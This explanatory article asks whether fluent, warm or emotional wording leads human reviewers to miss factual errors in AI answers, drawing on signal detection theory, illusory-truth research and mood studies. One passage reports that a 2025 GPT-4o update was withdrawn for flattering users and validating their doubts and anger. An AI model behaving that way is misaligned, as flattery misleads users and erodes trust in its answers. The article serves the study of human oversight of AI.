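# Does fluent, emotional writing make people miss factual errors in AI output?

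## The error-checking task and how detection is measured

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write fluent prose that is sometimes wrong, so someone has to find the errors. Suppose a hiker asks how long to cook pasta in a mountain hut, and the model answers that water boils at a higher temperature at altitude, so the pasta needs less time than at home. In fact, water boils at a lower temperature at altitude, so the pasta takes longer. Now suppose the model had written, "What a wonderful trip! You'll be tired and hungry, so here's some good news: water boils at a higher temperature up there, and your pasta will be ready even sooner than at home." Both answers make the same false claim but differ in tone, which is the manner of a text apart from the facts it states.

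Warm wording could cause readers to miss more errors in two ways. It might make them worse at telling true statements from false ones, or it might make them more willing to accept any statement, true or false, without reducing their ability to tell the difference. Both would increase the number of missed errors, so that count alone cannot distinguish between them.

### Who checks AI text

Ordinary users check answers, if at all, while doing something else. Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) used automated classifiers to analyze 9,830 conversations with Claude, the company's AI model, from one week in January 2026. In 1,209 of them, Claude had produced a document, code or other finished work. Users checked facts less often in those conversations than in the rest, by 3.7 percentage points. The finished look may have discouraged checking, but Anthropic also suggests that precision may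 matter less in such tasks, or that users may test the work outside the chat. Conversation logs record only the doubts that users typed, so the study measures visible checking and cannot show how many errors users noticed.

*Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) reported from leaked documents that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real users' conversations. A contractor reads the user's prompt, summarises what the user seems to want, then rates and critiques a set of candidate replies. One instruction guide calls for both accurate help and a style that is "clear, natural and appropriately warm" in the same sentence. Anthropic and Google also have people review some chats, according to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026).

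Raters often give preference ratings. They see two or more answers to the same request and mark the best one, or score each for overall quality. That single rating has to cover accuracy, usefulness, clarity and manner.

Developers use such ratings in reinforcement learning from human feedback. Typically they train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers raters will prefer. The language model then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this kind of process with several reward signals, including whether an answer is correct and whether users like it. If raters overlook an error, training may therefore reinforce the sort of answer that contained it.

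Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, had one group of crowdworkers mark 900 texts for ten kinds of error, while a separate group scored the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality, using whatever criteria they thought important. The researchers then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the score. Refusing to answer lowered it the most, and factual errors lowered it far less. The paper suggests this is because a refusal is obvious at a glance, while checking a fact takes work. The language models in the study are long out of date, but the result concerns the raters, and the suggested reason still applies.

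Professionals check AI drafts that go out under their own names, and this can remove many errors. *For the record*, a review of speech technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes made by speech recognition. It also warns that omissions are hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise what is missing.

### The parts of tone

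The warm pasta answer differs from the plain one in several ways at once, and many experiments have the same problem. People use the word "tone" for at least five different things.

Short words, familiar phrases and simple sentences make a text easy to read. Psychologists call this feeling of ease processing fluency, and have found that people are more likely to believe what they read easily. Emotional wording names feelings or stirs them ("wonderful", "heartbreaking"). Warmth is friendly, caring language that suggests good intentions toward the reader. It can come with little emotion, and a furious or frightening text can be emotional without being warm. Assertiveness is how certain a text sounds, whether or not it is accurate. Polish is the finished look that clean grammar, orderly headings and a professional layout give a text, though a highly polished text, such as a contract, can still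 be very hard to read.

Complexity and assertiveness tend to vary together in practice. Hosking and colleagues instructed language models to answer in simple or complex language and, separately, in a cautious or authoritative manner. Raters tended to give answers that were low in one quality lower marks for the other as well. If people catch different numbers of errors in simple and complex answers, the difference could therefore come from either complexity or assertiveness.

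Assertiveness raises another difficulty, because hedging a sentence changes what it claims as well as how it sounds. "Water may boil at a higher temperature" is a weaker claim than "water boils at a higher temperature", so a reader who flags only the second may be responding to the difference in meaning. Warmth is easier to add without changing the existing claims, although the added sentences can contain new ones.

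Readers can score accuracy separately from empathy and readability. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes an experiment in which 49 health professionals evaluated 20 replies to patients, half by doctors and half by GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model. The model's replies scored higher on empathy and readability, with no significant difference on accuracy. Greater empathy did not visibly raise the accuracy scores, but the sample of replies was small and had no planted errors to test whether those scores were right.

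### Trust, agreement, persuasion and detection

Studies of AI text report several outcomes that sound alike, and a change in one need not bring a change in the others.

Trust is an attitude toward the source. A reader may trust a chatbot in general and still notice that one of its answers has the physics backwards. Agreement means accepting a particular answer. Accepting a wrong answer is over-reliance, but a good checker should accept a right one, so a rise in agreement means little unless researchers separate the true answers from the false ones. Persuasion is a change in belief or intention, measured before and after reading. True statements persuade people too, and a reader can spot a wrong date in an essay and still be persuaded of its conclusion.

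In a detection task, the reader marks the specific items that are false and leaves the true ones alone. To score the task, a researcher must know in advance which items are false, so many experiments use seeded errors, which are mistakes the researcher has deliberately placed in the text.

A simulation by Biro and colleagues, published in 2025, shows that physicians can trust AI-drafted replies and still miss errors in them. PC Med Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes the design. The researchers gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply, and four of the drafts contained errors. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. Yet physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the erroneous drafts unedited, according to a summary from epocrates, a medical reference service. The trade magazine Medical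 Economics reported that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. A survey of the physicians' confidence would not have revealed these misses. The simulation did not vary tone, so it cannot show whether the tone of the drafts contributed to them.

How much people like a model's output is an equally poor proxy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o partly because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. Within days, OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it flattered people and validated their doubts and anger.

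Even when raters are asked directly about facts, their answers can reflect other qualities of the reply. Hosking and colleagues showed some raters a reply that a model had written for a different prompt. Its factual accuracy did not depend on the prompt, and the instructions told raters to judge facts in absolute terms, but the raters still marked such replies as less factual. They had apparently decided that the reply was bad overall and then marked it down in every respect. The same habit could lead raters to judge a warm or polished answer as more factual than it is.

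### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and threshold

A fair score of error detection starts from two proportions. The hit rate H is the share of false items that the checker flags as false. The false-alarm rate F is the share of true items that the checker wrongly flags. Both are necessary because a checker who flags everything catches every error without telling false items from true ones.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists first developed for perception, turns this pair of numbers into two others. Suppose every statement raises some amount of doubt in the reader. False statements raise more on average, but the amounts vary, so the doubts form two overlapping bell curves, one for true items and one for false. The reader flags a statement when the doubt passes a certain level. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the two curves, in units of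 their spread. The flagging threshold, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, a 2026 paper that applies the theory to the decisions of language models, gives the standard formulas, here with F for the false-alarm rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the average. The proportion is the share of the area under the curve that lies to the left of that position. Half the area lies to the left of the average, so z(0.50) is 0. About 84% lies to the left of the point one standard deviation above the average, so z(0.84) is about 1, and z(0.16) is about −1. The conversion stretches the ends of the scale, so going from 50% to 60% raises z by 0.25, while going from 89% to 99% raises it by 1.1. This fits the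 intuition that the last few errors are the hardest to catch.

A d′ of 0 means that the checker flags false items no more often than true ones. For comparison, in *Using a signal detection approach to understand the impacts of processing fluency*, Fort and Shulman (2024) asked 1,019 people to judge 20 short claims about topics such as politics, health and celebrities, and found an average d′ of 0.98. Someone with that score and no bias toward or against flagging gets about 69% of items right. A positive c means that the checker is reluctant to flag items, which lowers both hits and false alarms.

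Fort and Shulman, like many others who study misinformation, reverse these labels. They count a true item judged true as a hit and a false item judged true as a false alarm. The value of d′ is the same under either convention, but c changes sign, so "conservative" takes on the opposite meaning. In their usage, a conservative participant tends to judge items false, whereas a reviewer who is conservative about flagging errors tends to accept items as true.

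The formulas assume that the two curves are bell-shaped and equally wide, which is not always true of real data. Fort and Shulman found that their measures of sensitivity and bias were correlated (r = −0.61), a sign that at least one of the assumptions did not hold. When checkers rate their doubt on a scale, researchers can instead use the area under the ROC curve, as *Rejecting conspiracies doesn't necessarily mean that you're smart* does. This area is the probability that a randomly chosen false item gets a higher doubt rating than a randomly chosen true one, counting ties as half, and it requires no assumption about the shape of the two curves.

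### A worked example

A hypothetical reviewer reads 100 false and 100 true items in plain wording, then an equally difficult set in warm wording. The table shows one result for the plain text and two possible results for the warm text.

| Text | False items flagged | True items flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 1.37 | 0.16 |
| Warm, outcome A | 55 of 100 | 10 of 100 | 1.41 | 0.58 |
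| Warm, outcome B | 55 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 0.97 | 0.36 |

For the plain text, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.20) is −0.84, so d′, the difference between them, is 1.37 when calculated from unrounded values. In both warm outcomes the reviewer misses 45 errors, compared with 30 in the plain text, so the two would look identical in a study that reported only misses. In outcome A, the reviewer also wrongly flags half as many true items as before. Sensitivity is, if anything, slightly higher, but the reviewer has become more lenient toward true and false statements alike. In outcome B, hits drop but false alarms don't change, so d′ falls by 0.4, which means the warm wording has made false statements harder to tell from true ones.

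The threshold c also rises in outcome B, even though the reviewer still flags 20 in 100 true items and so has not moved the cut-off relative to them. It rises because c is measured from the midpoint between the two curves, which shifts when the curves move closer together. A rise in c is therefore weak evidence of leniency unless d′ has held steady. The example also treats the counts as exact, but with one reviewer and 200 items per condition, chance alone would produce a gap of 0.4 or more in d′ about one time in seven.

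Research on Bad News, an online game that teaches players the tricks of disinformation, shows why the two measures need to be separated. Early evaluations found that players rated fake headlines as less reliable after playing. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, describe how two of them re-analysed the earlier data with signal detection methods. In all but two cases, players had become more sceptical of headlines in general but no better at telling true from false. One exception was a study in India that had used different headlines before and after the game. Seabrooke and colleagues repeated it with 150 Indian participants, swapped the two sets of headlines for half of them, and found no improvement. The earlier evaluations had mistaken a general shift toward doubt for skill, which is the reverse of outcome A.

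The two outcomes call for different fixes. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains that, in the theory, an observer can adjust the threshold to the payoffs for hits and false alarms. In outcome A, a manager could therefore tell the reviewer to flag at a lower level of doubt, or reward catches more generously. Getting back to 70 hits would then produce about 19 false alarms per 100 true items, roughly the same trade-off as with the plain text. This may not be worth doing. If 5% of statements are false, a batch of 2,000 contains 100 errors, and the lenient reviewer misses 15 more of them than before but raises 190 fewer false alarms, each of which would have taken someone time to check. In medicine, the 15 errors probably matter more than the time saved, but they may not in product descriptions.

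The same instruction works badly in outcome B. With d′ at 0.97, a reviewer who flags enough to catch 70 errors in 100 will also flag about 33 true items in 100, or about 625 in the batch of 2,000, compared with 380 for plain text. Pressure to be stricter restores the hits only by adding wasted work. The reviewer needs better evidence about each statement. *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a 2026 framework for human oversight of AI systems, lists the conditions that stop people noticing relevant cues: poorly designed interfaces, too little time, and gaps in attention, motivation or training. Remedies include putting sources beside each claim, allowing more time per page, and rewriting the answer in plain words before review, provided the rewrite leaves every claim, including the false ones, unchanged.

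## How ease of reading affects judgments of truth

Rewriting an answer in plain words carries a risk because it makes the answer easier to read, and people tend to believe what they read easily. Psychologists have studied this since the 1970s, mostly by showing people short trivia statements one at a time. Few studies used paragraphs of ordinary prose, and fewer still counted the errors that readers caught.

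### From ease to belief

Most people don't know whether Osorno is in Chile. When they read the statement "Osorno is in Chile", they don't directly observe the mental work of recognising the letters and combining the meanings of the words, but they do feel how easy it was. The statement might be easy to read because the print is clear, the words are familiar or they have met the fact before, and they can't tell which from the feeling alone. If they have to decide whether the statement is true, they tend to take the ease as a sign that it fits what they know and is therefore probably true.

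Readers can go wrong at the last step, when they attribute the feeling of ease to a cause, and the cause they choose depends on what they are trying to judge. Psychologists use the term "naive theories" for the everyday assumptions people use to interpret such feelings. In Fort and Shulman's example, students leaving an exam take the ease of the questions as a sign of how well they did. *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency* (Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2017) collects many other cases. People judged food additives riskier when the names were hard to pronounce, and expected an exercise to take longer when its instructions were in an awkward font. Ease can therefore affect judgments of safety or effort as well as truth.

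In 1999, Reber and Schwarz asked people to judge whether statements of the form "Town A is in country B" were true. Half of them were. The statements differed only in the colour of their letters against a white background. People judged statements in strong colours such as blue and red to be true more often than chance, and those in paler colours such as yellow and light blue at about the chance rate. Because the wording was equally simple in both conditions, the result shows an effect of legibility, not of writing style.

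In 2000, McGlone and Tofighbakhsh tested rhyme, which is closer to writing style, by rewording little-known aphorisms while keeping their meaning. People rated "What sobriety conceals, alcohol reveals" as a more accurate description of human behaviour than "What sobriety conceals, alcohol unmasks". The rhyming version's advantage shrank when the experimenters told people to separate a saying's poetic qualities from its content. Because aphorisms have no agreed truth value, the experiment could show that rhyme made people more accepting, but not whether it made them worse at spotting false sayings.

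### Repetition

Most of the evidence comes from studies of repetition, which makes a statement easier to process without changing its wording. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977), in *Frequency and the conference of referential validity*, asked people to judge the truth of 60 plausible but obscure statements on subjects such as politics, sports and the arts, and to say how sure they were. They did this three times, two weeks apart, and some statements appeared every time. Belief in the repeated statements rose, whether they were true or false, while belief in the others did not change. Psychologists now call this the illusory truth effect.

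*The truth about the truth* (Dechêne, Stahl and colleagues, 2010) pooled 51 studies of how repeating a statement affects how true people rate it. It measured the effect as d, the difference between two average ratings divided by the spread of the ratings. The effect was about 0.4 between the first and second ratings of the same statements, and about 0.5 between repeated and new statements in the same session.

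*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) has since expanded the pool to 182 studies and 31,184 participants. Small studies tended to report the largest effects, a common sign that researchers have left weak results unpublished. After correcting for this, Ye and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.37 (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44). If ratings follow a bell curve, a random rating of repeated material would be higher than a random rating of new material about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect. The effect varied a great deal between studies. It was 0.41 for standard trivia statements but only 0.17 for news headlines, perhaps because headlines make readers more wary.

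The comparison between true and false statements matters most for error checking. Repetition raised belief in true statements by 0.46 and in false ones by 0.33, but the difference was not significant after Ye and colleagues controlled for other features of the studies. If both rise by about the same amount, repetition mainly makes people less likely to flag any statement as false, and has little effect on how well they tell true statements from false ones.

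The shift can be large when people are close to guessing. In *Is it all about the feeling?* (Stump, Rummel and Voss, 2021), 97 students sorted difficult German trivia statements by topic, then judged a mixture of old and new statements as true or false. The study's statistical model implies that students called a typical new statement true 51% of the time and a typical repeated one 73% of the time after ten minutes, which means repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 2.6. After a week, the figures were 54% and 66%. If the ten-minute factor applied to the hypothetical reviewer who flagged 70 of 100 false items and 20 of 100 true ones, those counts would fall to about 47 and 9. A real reviewer would probably shift less, because the experimenters chose statements that students could not settle from knowledge.

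Response times provide similar evidence. *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, a 2026 diffusion-model study, treats each judgment as a gradual build-up of evidence towards one of two answers. Repetition shortened reading times and biased people towards answering "true". When the analysis counted reading time as part of the decision, evidence for "true" also built up faster for repeated statements.

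Ease may not explain all of this. Unkelbach and Rom proposed a referential theory, in which a statement seems true when it links concepts in memory that fit together. Reading "Osorno is in Chile" strengthens the link between the town and the country, so the statement seems more coherent the next time. It also becomes easier to process, but in this theory the ease is partly a by-product. If this theory is right, a sentence that reads easily because its words are short would not gain the same credibility, and the repetition studies would be a poor guide to the effect of good prose.

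Repeating a claim makes it more believable even when the wording changes, which suggests that visual ease is not the only cause. Ye and colleagues found an effect of 0.63 for reworded repetitions and 0.36 for exact ones, though the difference was not significant and only 16 results came from reworded statements. A user who asks a chatbot the same question three times and gets the same mistake in three phrasings may therefore believe it more each time.

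Ease of reading may also need a contrast with harder text to affect judgments of truth. Stump and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Dechêne's group in which repetition raised belief only when repeated and new statements appeared in the same list. In the 2026 meta-analysis, studies that gave repeated statements to one group and new ones to another had an average effect of 0.17, but this estimate is based on only five results, and its confidence interval runs from −0.28 to 0.61. Professional reviewers may read only smooth AI drafts all day. If a contrast is necessary, ease should affect them less than someone who switches between a chatbot and a badly written manual.

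### When readers already know the answer

In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), Fazio and colleagues found that repeating a statement increased belief in it even when participants knew better, which they called "knowledge neglect". They used a knowledge check after the experiment to establish what each participant knew. Researchers had long assumed that repetition increased belief only in statements people knew nothing about.

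They also compared two models of whether people use ease or knowledge first. In the fluency-first model, readers answer "true" straight away if a statement feels easy enough to read, and search their memory only if it doesn't. In the knowledge-first model, readers search their memory first and rely on ease only if they find nothing. The fluency-first model fitted the data better. If people do read this way, a smooth sentence could stop expert reviewers from consulting what they know.

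*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) found two problems in that comparison. The knowledge-first model had more parameters than the data could determine, and it assumed that people recognise a falsehood as readily as a truth, when recognising a falsehood is probably harder. A reader who sees "Animals in the desert are often nocturnal, which means they sleep during the night" has to recall the correct fact and then notice that the sentence contradicts it, whereas the true version matches memory. With both problems fixed, the two models did about equally well on seven earlier data sets.

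New experiments then supported the knowledge-first model. In one, 198 people judged statements that were true, plausibly false or blatantly false. Repetition made people more likely to answer "true", with effect sizes (d) of 0.37 for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for blatant ones. Only that model fitted this pattern. Knowledge therefore reduced the effect of repetition but did not remove it, even for blatant falsehoods.

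In a further experiment, 126 participants read a sentence before each statement. Before "Helicopter is an airplane without an engine", for example, some read that helicopters need fuel while gliders do not, and others read something irrelevant. Participants answered "true" more often to true statements than to false ones, and this gap was larger after helpful sentences (d = 4.1) than after irrelevant ones (d = 2.2). Yet the effect of repetition was no smaller after a helpful sentence. This supports placing the relevant fact next to the claim, which helps reviewers tell true from false even if it doesn't fully remove the tendency to accept repeated claims.

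The effect of repetition also depends on what people do when they first read a statement. In the data pooled by Ye and colleagues, the effect was 0.47 when people had simply read the statements and 0.10 when they had judged whether each was true. This protection seems to fade after about two days. General warnings that some statements might be false made no reliable difference, and in earlier work, paying people for accuracy did not remove the effect either. A reviewer who marks each claim as true or false on the first pass should therefore be less susceptible to this effect than one who reads the whole draft for sense before checking it.

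### The Moses illusion and hard-to-read fonts

Most people answer "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They know that the ark was Noah's, but they don't notice the wrong name. Moses and Noah are both Old Testament figures with famous stories about water, which makes them similar enough for the question to pass a quick check. This task resembles everyday error detection more closely than the trivia studies do, because the reader has the right knowledge, the mistake is in a part of the sentence that nobody has asked about, and the reader is trying to answer a question rather than look for errors.

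Song and Schwarz (2008) printed questions containing an error in an easy or a difficult font, and people who read the difficult font were more likely to notice the error. The difficult font also lowered the share of correct answers to an ordinary question with no error in it. People seem to have distrusted whatever answer came to mind first, which helped when that answer was wrong and hurt when it was right. This is closer to a general increase in doubt than to a better ability to tell flawed questions from sound ones, although a single question without an error is too little to measure that ability.

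The experiment built on a broader claim by Alter and colleagues (2007) that difficulty prompts careful thought. They used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the solver has to find the price of the ball. The answer is five cents, though ten comes to mind first. They reported that people solved more of these puzzles in a hard-to-read font, supposedly because the feeling of difficulty made them slow down.

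Later studies did not replicate the finding. *Disfluent Fonts Don't Help People Solve Math Problems* (Meyer et al., 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment and found no effect on the share of correct solutions. It also looked for conditions under which the font might help, such as high or low cognitive ability, and found none. The difficult fonts slowed people down slightly but did not improve their reasoning. Many Labs 2, a large replication project published in 2018, also failed to replicate a different experiment from the 2007 paper, which used logic problems.

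These replications did not use Moses questions, so they do not directly refute Song and Schwarz, but they remove most of the support for the proposed explanation. Song and Schwarz's font experiment was also small, so there is no good reason to expect that printing AI drafts in a hard-to-read typeface would help reviewers catch more errors.

### Ease as a cue that people learn

People may connect ease with truth because the two usually go together. Unkelbach tested this in 2007 by having participants judge statements and giving them feedback in a learning phase where the easy-to-read statements tended to be false. Afterwards, participants were less inclined to believe statements that they found easy to process. This also applied when the ease came from repetition instead of colour contrast. People who had learned from colour contrast that easy meant false then judged repeated statements to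 be less true than new ones. How people interpret ease therefore depends on experience, which can teach them to treat it as a sign that a statement is false.

Information about particular statements can also reverse the effect. Ye and colleagues found that repetition lowered belief by 0.18 on average when studies gave signs that a statement was false, but raised it by 0.43 when there was no sign either way. Feedback after the first reading worked best, and phrases such as "it is unlikely that" also reversed the effect, but labels marking a statement as disputed or false made no reliable difference. Only a handful of results support each of these comparisons.

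Relying on ease can be sensible if people learn what it means. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* argues this with a formal model in which a person hears the same claim several times from a source. When the source usually tells the truth, believing the claim more with each repetition makes the person's beliefs more accurate overall, though it also leads to some errors. Stump and colleagues likewise cite an argument by Reber and Unkelbach that trusting ease may be a good strategy for people who must decide under uncertainty.

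Ease of reading is evidence that a claim is true only if true claims feel easy to read more often than false ones. Suppose a body of writing contains 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and that 60 of the true claims and 40 of the false ones feel easy. A claim that feels easy then has a 60% chance of being true, compared with 50% for a claim picked at random. But if an author writes true and false claims equally smoothly, so that 80 of each feel easy, a claim that feels easy has a 50% chance of being true, the same as any other claim.

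Whether readers should trust ease therefore depends on the source. Struggling students often write clumsily about topics they have misunderstood, so their clumsiness is useful evidence. But if a language model describes the boiling point of water just as smoothly when it is wrong, readers who trust ease will be misled. Unkelbach's result suggests that readers could unlearn this habit, but his participants needed feedback on individual statements, which chatbot users rarely get. Readers also wouldn't need to reverse the habit fully. If the model's true and false claims read equally well, readers should ignore ease, since treating it as a sign of falsehood would only produce false alarms.

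### Whether ease works through pleasant feeling

Easy reading may feel good, and people may mistake that feeling for a sign of truth. If so, anything else that makes readers feel good, such as a pleasant emotional tone, could have a similar effect. Some physical evidence suggests that easy reading does feel good. Stump and colleagues describe a study that recorded the facial muscles of people reading groups of three words. When the words were related, and so easier to process, the smiling muscle became more active and the frowning muscle relaxed.

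To test the second step, Stump and colleagues flashed a happy, sad or neutral face for 17 milliseconds after each statement, too briefly for most people to see it clearly. If repeated statements seem true because they feel pleasant, a sad face should weaken the effect. It did in the test after a week, when repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 1.7 with neutral faces but by only about 1.2 with sad ones. Sad faces made no difference in the test after ten minutes, and happy faces made no difference in either test.

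In their other experiment, which used no faces, they falsely told some of the 75 participants that hidden images might affect their feelings. This gave those participants another explanation for any pleasant reaction. Repetition multiplied the odds of a "true" answer by 2.4 in the control group and by about 1.7 in the group given the false explanation. This is the stronger of the two results, though the story about hidden images may also have made people more suspicious of any first impression, pleasant or not.

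An earlier study by Unkelbach and others casts doubt on the role of pleasant feeling. Participants judged positive statements truer than negative ones, but repetition increased belief in both by about the same amount, which would be surprising if repetition worked by adding pleasant feeling. The researchers called their conclusion preliminary because it relied on finding no difference. On balance, pleasant feeling probably contributes to the effect, but the evidence comes from small student samples and does not show that this feeling is the main cause.

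### Ease in whole passages of prose

Studies that change the writing itself mostly measure readers' impressions. Okuhara and colleagues describe an experiment by Oppenheimer in which needlessly complex words and sentences led readers to think less of an essay's author. In another experiment, Rennekamp rewrote a company's financial report with shorter sentences, simpler terms and easier grammar. People who read the clearer version were more likely to feel that they could trust the report. They also judged the company more favourably when the news was good and more harshly when it was bad. This suggests that they took in more of what the report said, rather than simply becoming more accepting. That could help a reviewer, who has to understand a claim before checking it, but readers who take in more of a report also take in more of its errors. Rennekamp did not plant any errors, so the experiment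 did not test whether clearer writing affects how many readers notice.

Fort and Shulman measured how well people detect false claims after making reading or thinking feel easy or hard. Some participants read an article on technology regulation, written either in plain language at about a ninth-grade reading level or in pedantic language at university level. For instance, the plain version used "reject" where the pedantic one used "falsify". Other participants listed either two leaders of technology companies or eight, which is much harder. Everyone then judged the same 20 claims.

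Average sensitivity (d′) was almost the same after the easy tasks (0.98) as after the hard ones (0.99). Based on the reported spread of scores, the margin of error on that difference is about 0.1 either way, so the study rules out a drop close to the 0.4 in the worked example. There was no clear change in bias either, as people were not consistently more willing to call claims true after the easy tasks.

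Fort and Shulman nevertheless conclude that ease can improve detection by making people feel more capable. In their analysis, people who found the task easier felt better able to understand current affairs, and people who felt more able had slightly higher sensitivity (d′). Ease raised d′ by only 0.01 for the article and 0.02 for the listing task through this route. Participants also rated their ability after judging the claims, so Fort and Shulman acknowledge that performing well may have raised confidence rather than the reverse. Average confidence was also slightly lower in the easy groups than in the hard ones, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that ease improves detection by raising confidence.

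More importantly for AI text, the easy passage in this experiment came before the claims instead of containing them. The result suggests that a pleasant, readable introduction does not make readers worse at judging unrelated statements that follow. An error inside a smooth paragraph is a different case, because readers can easily mistake the ease of reading a claim for evidence that it is true. The trivia experiments made the claims themselves easier to process, but they used colours and repetition rather than writing style. To settle the matter for prose, an experiment would need to place the same true and false claims in clear and clumsy versions of a passage, then count both hits and false alarms.

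## How mood, emotional content and stories affect scrutiny

Easy reading can feel pleasant, but readers' feelings also have other sources. A reviewer may open an AI draft in a good mood because it is Friday, or in a bad one after an argument at home. Psychologists call this incidental emotion because the text didn't cause it. Integral emotion comes from the text itself, as when an answer about a lump in the neck frightens the person who asked. A story can also absorb readers so fully that they don't ask whether the details are right. Researchers have studied these influences with different tasks, few of which involved finding factual errors.

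### Incidental mood

In a 1983 study by Schwarz and Clore, interviewers telephoned people on sunny or rainy days and asked how satisfied they were with their lives. People gave higher ratings on sunny days, but the difference disappeared when the interviewer first asked about the weather. Schwarz, Bless and Bohner (1990), in *Mood and persuasion*, explain this with a theory called feelings as information. People often simplify a hard judgment by asking themselves how they feel about the matter, and they can't easily tell a reaction to the matter from a mood they already had. Once the question about the weather reminds them of another cause for their mood, they stop treating it as evidence.

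The weather result looks fragile. Lucas and Lawless (2013) compared life satisfaction with daily weather for more than a million Americans and found at most tiny effects. Studies using other tasks do support the underlying idea. Stump and colleagues describe an experiment by Garcia-Marques and others in which people in a positive mood judged more statements to be true than people in a neutral mood. In a related study, a good mood made things seem more familiar, but not to people who could attribute their mood to something else.

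If mood did only this, happy readers would accept more of everything, true or false, which amounts to a higher threshold for flagging errors. Schwarz and colleagues also discuss the possibility that mood changes how carefully people read. On this account, people take a bad mood as a sign that something is wrong and attend to details, but take a good mood as a sign that the situation is safe and rely on shortcuts, such as whether the author seems likeable. Happy readers would then be worse at telling good material from bad, which is closer to a loss of sensitivity.

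To separate these possibilities, researchers put people in a good or bad mood and gave them strong or weak arguments for a position they opposed. If a good mood only makes people more agreeable, it should make both kinds of argument more persuasive. If it makes them careless, the gap in persuasiveness between strong and weak arguments should shrink.

In another 1990 paper, *Mood and persuasion*, Bless and colleagues reported two such experiments with 162 female university students. In the first, strong arguments persuaded sad students and weak ones did not, while happy students were equally persuaded by both. When the experimenters told happy students to pay attention to the content, strong arguments persuaded them more than weak ones. In the second experiment, some students did a distracting task while they took in the message. Distraction removed the advantage of strong arguments among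 sad students but made no difference to happy ones, as one would expect if happy students were not thinking hard about the arguments anyway.

Happy readers could show a smaller gap between strong and weak arguments even if they read everything closely. Schwarz and colleagues point out that a good mood might simply lower the standard for an acceptable argument, so that weak arguments pass too. The second experiment matters because a lower standard would not by itself explain why distraction affected only the sad students.

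The effect of mood also depends on reading time. Mackie and Worth (1989) gave people in positive or neutral moods a strong or weak message, and either limited their reading time or let them read as long as they wanted. Under the time limit, neutral readers distinguished strong arguments from weak ones, but happy readers did not. Without the limit, happy readers spent longer on the message than neutral readers and took account of argument quality. The pattern held for two ways of inducing mood and two topics. Mackie and Worth concluded that a good mood takes up mental capacity, perhaps by bringing other pleasant thoughts to mind, and that extra time makes up for it. This would make a good mood riskier for a reviewer with an hourly page quota than for one who sets their own pace.

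Wegener, Petty and Smith (1995), in *Positive mood can increase or decrease message scrutiny*, argued instead that happy people want to stay happy, so they pay more attention than others to whether an activity will feel good. On this account, they avoid thinking hard about a depressing message but gladly think about a pleasant one. In the first experiment, happy people scrutinised a message more than people in a neutral mood did when it posed no threat to their mood. In the second, happy people scrutinised an uplifting message more than sad people did, and a depressing one less. Many earlier experiments had used unwelcome proposals, which could explain why happy people had seemed careless.

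This account reverses the prediction for a friendly answer. If a chatbot writes cheerfully about a holiday, a happy reader should read the answer closely and be more likely to notice that the ferry times make no sense. But all of these experiments tested responses to arguments, which are a poor substitute for facts. A weak argument can consist entirely of true sentences, so a reader can miss its weakness without missing a factual error.

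### Mood and gullibility

Experiments on lie detection are closer to this question, because each statement is either true or false. In *On being happy and gullible* (2008), Forgas and East tested how mood affects people's judgments of deception. Forgas's *On The Role of Affect in Interpersonal Trust* describes the experiment in detail. Participants watched a happy, neutral or sad film, then judged videos of people denying a theft. Half of the speakers were telling the truth, and the liars had been promised free cinema tickets if they were believed. Participants in a negative mood detected the lies better than chance, while those in a neutral or positive mood did not.

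People in a neutral mood did no better than chance, so the experiment shows more clearly that a bad mood helps than that a good mood hurts. It also used video, which let viewers watch faces and gestures as well as listen. According to *The influence of affective states on the process of lie detection*, people detect lies better when they concentrate on what a speaker says instead of on nonverbal signs, and sad people should be more inclined to do so. If so, a bad mood would help less with written text, which has no face to distract the reader.

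Forgas describes several other experiments with similar results. In one, students saw a woman interrupt a lecture in a staged incident. A week later, the experimenters manipulated the students' moods and asked them misleading questions, such as whether they had seen the intruder in the brown coat, when there had been no brown coat. A signal detection analysis confirmed that students in a negative mood were better at telling real details from suggested ones. In another experiment, people in a positive mood found more meaning in random strings of New Age phrases or psychological jargon than people in neutral or negative moods did. People who saw more meaning also tended to be more confident in their answers (r = 0.23), so they may have had little sense of being misled.

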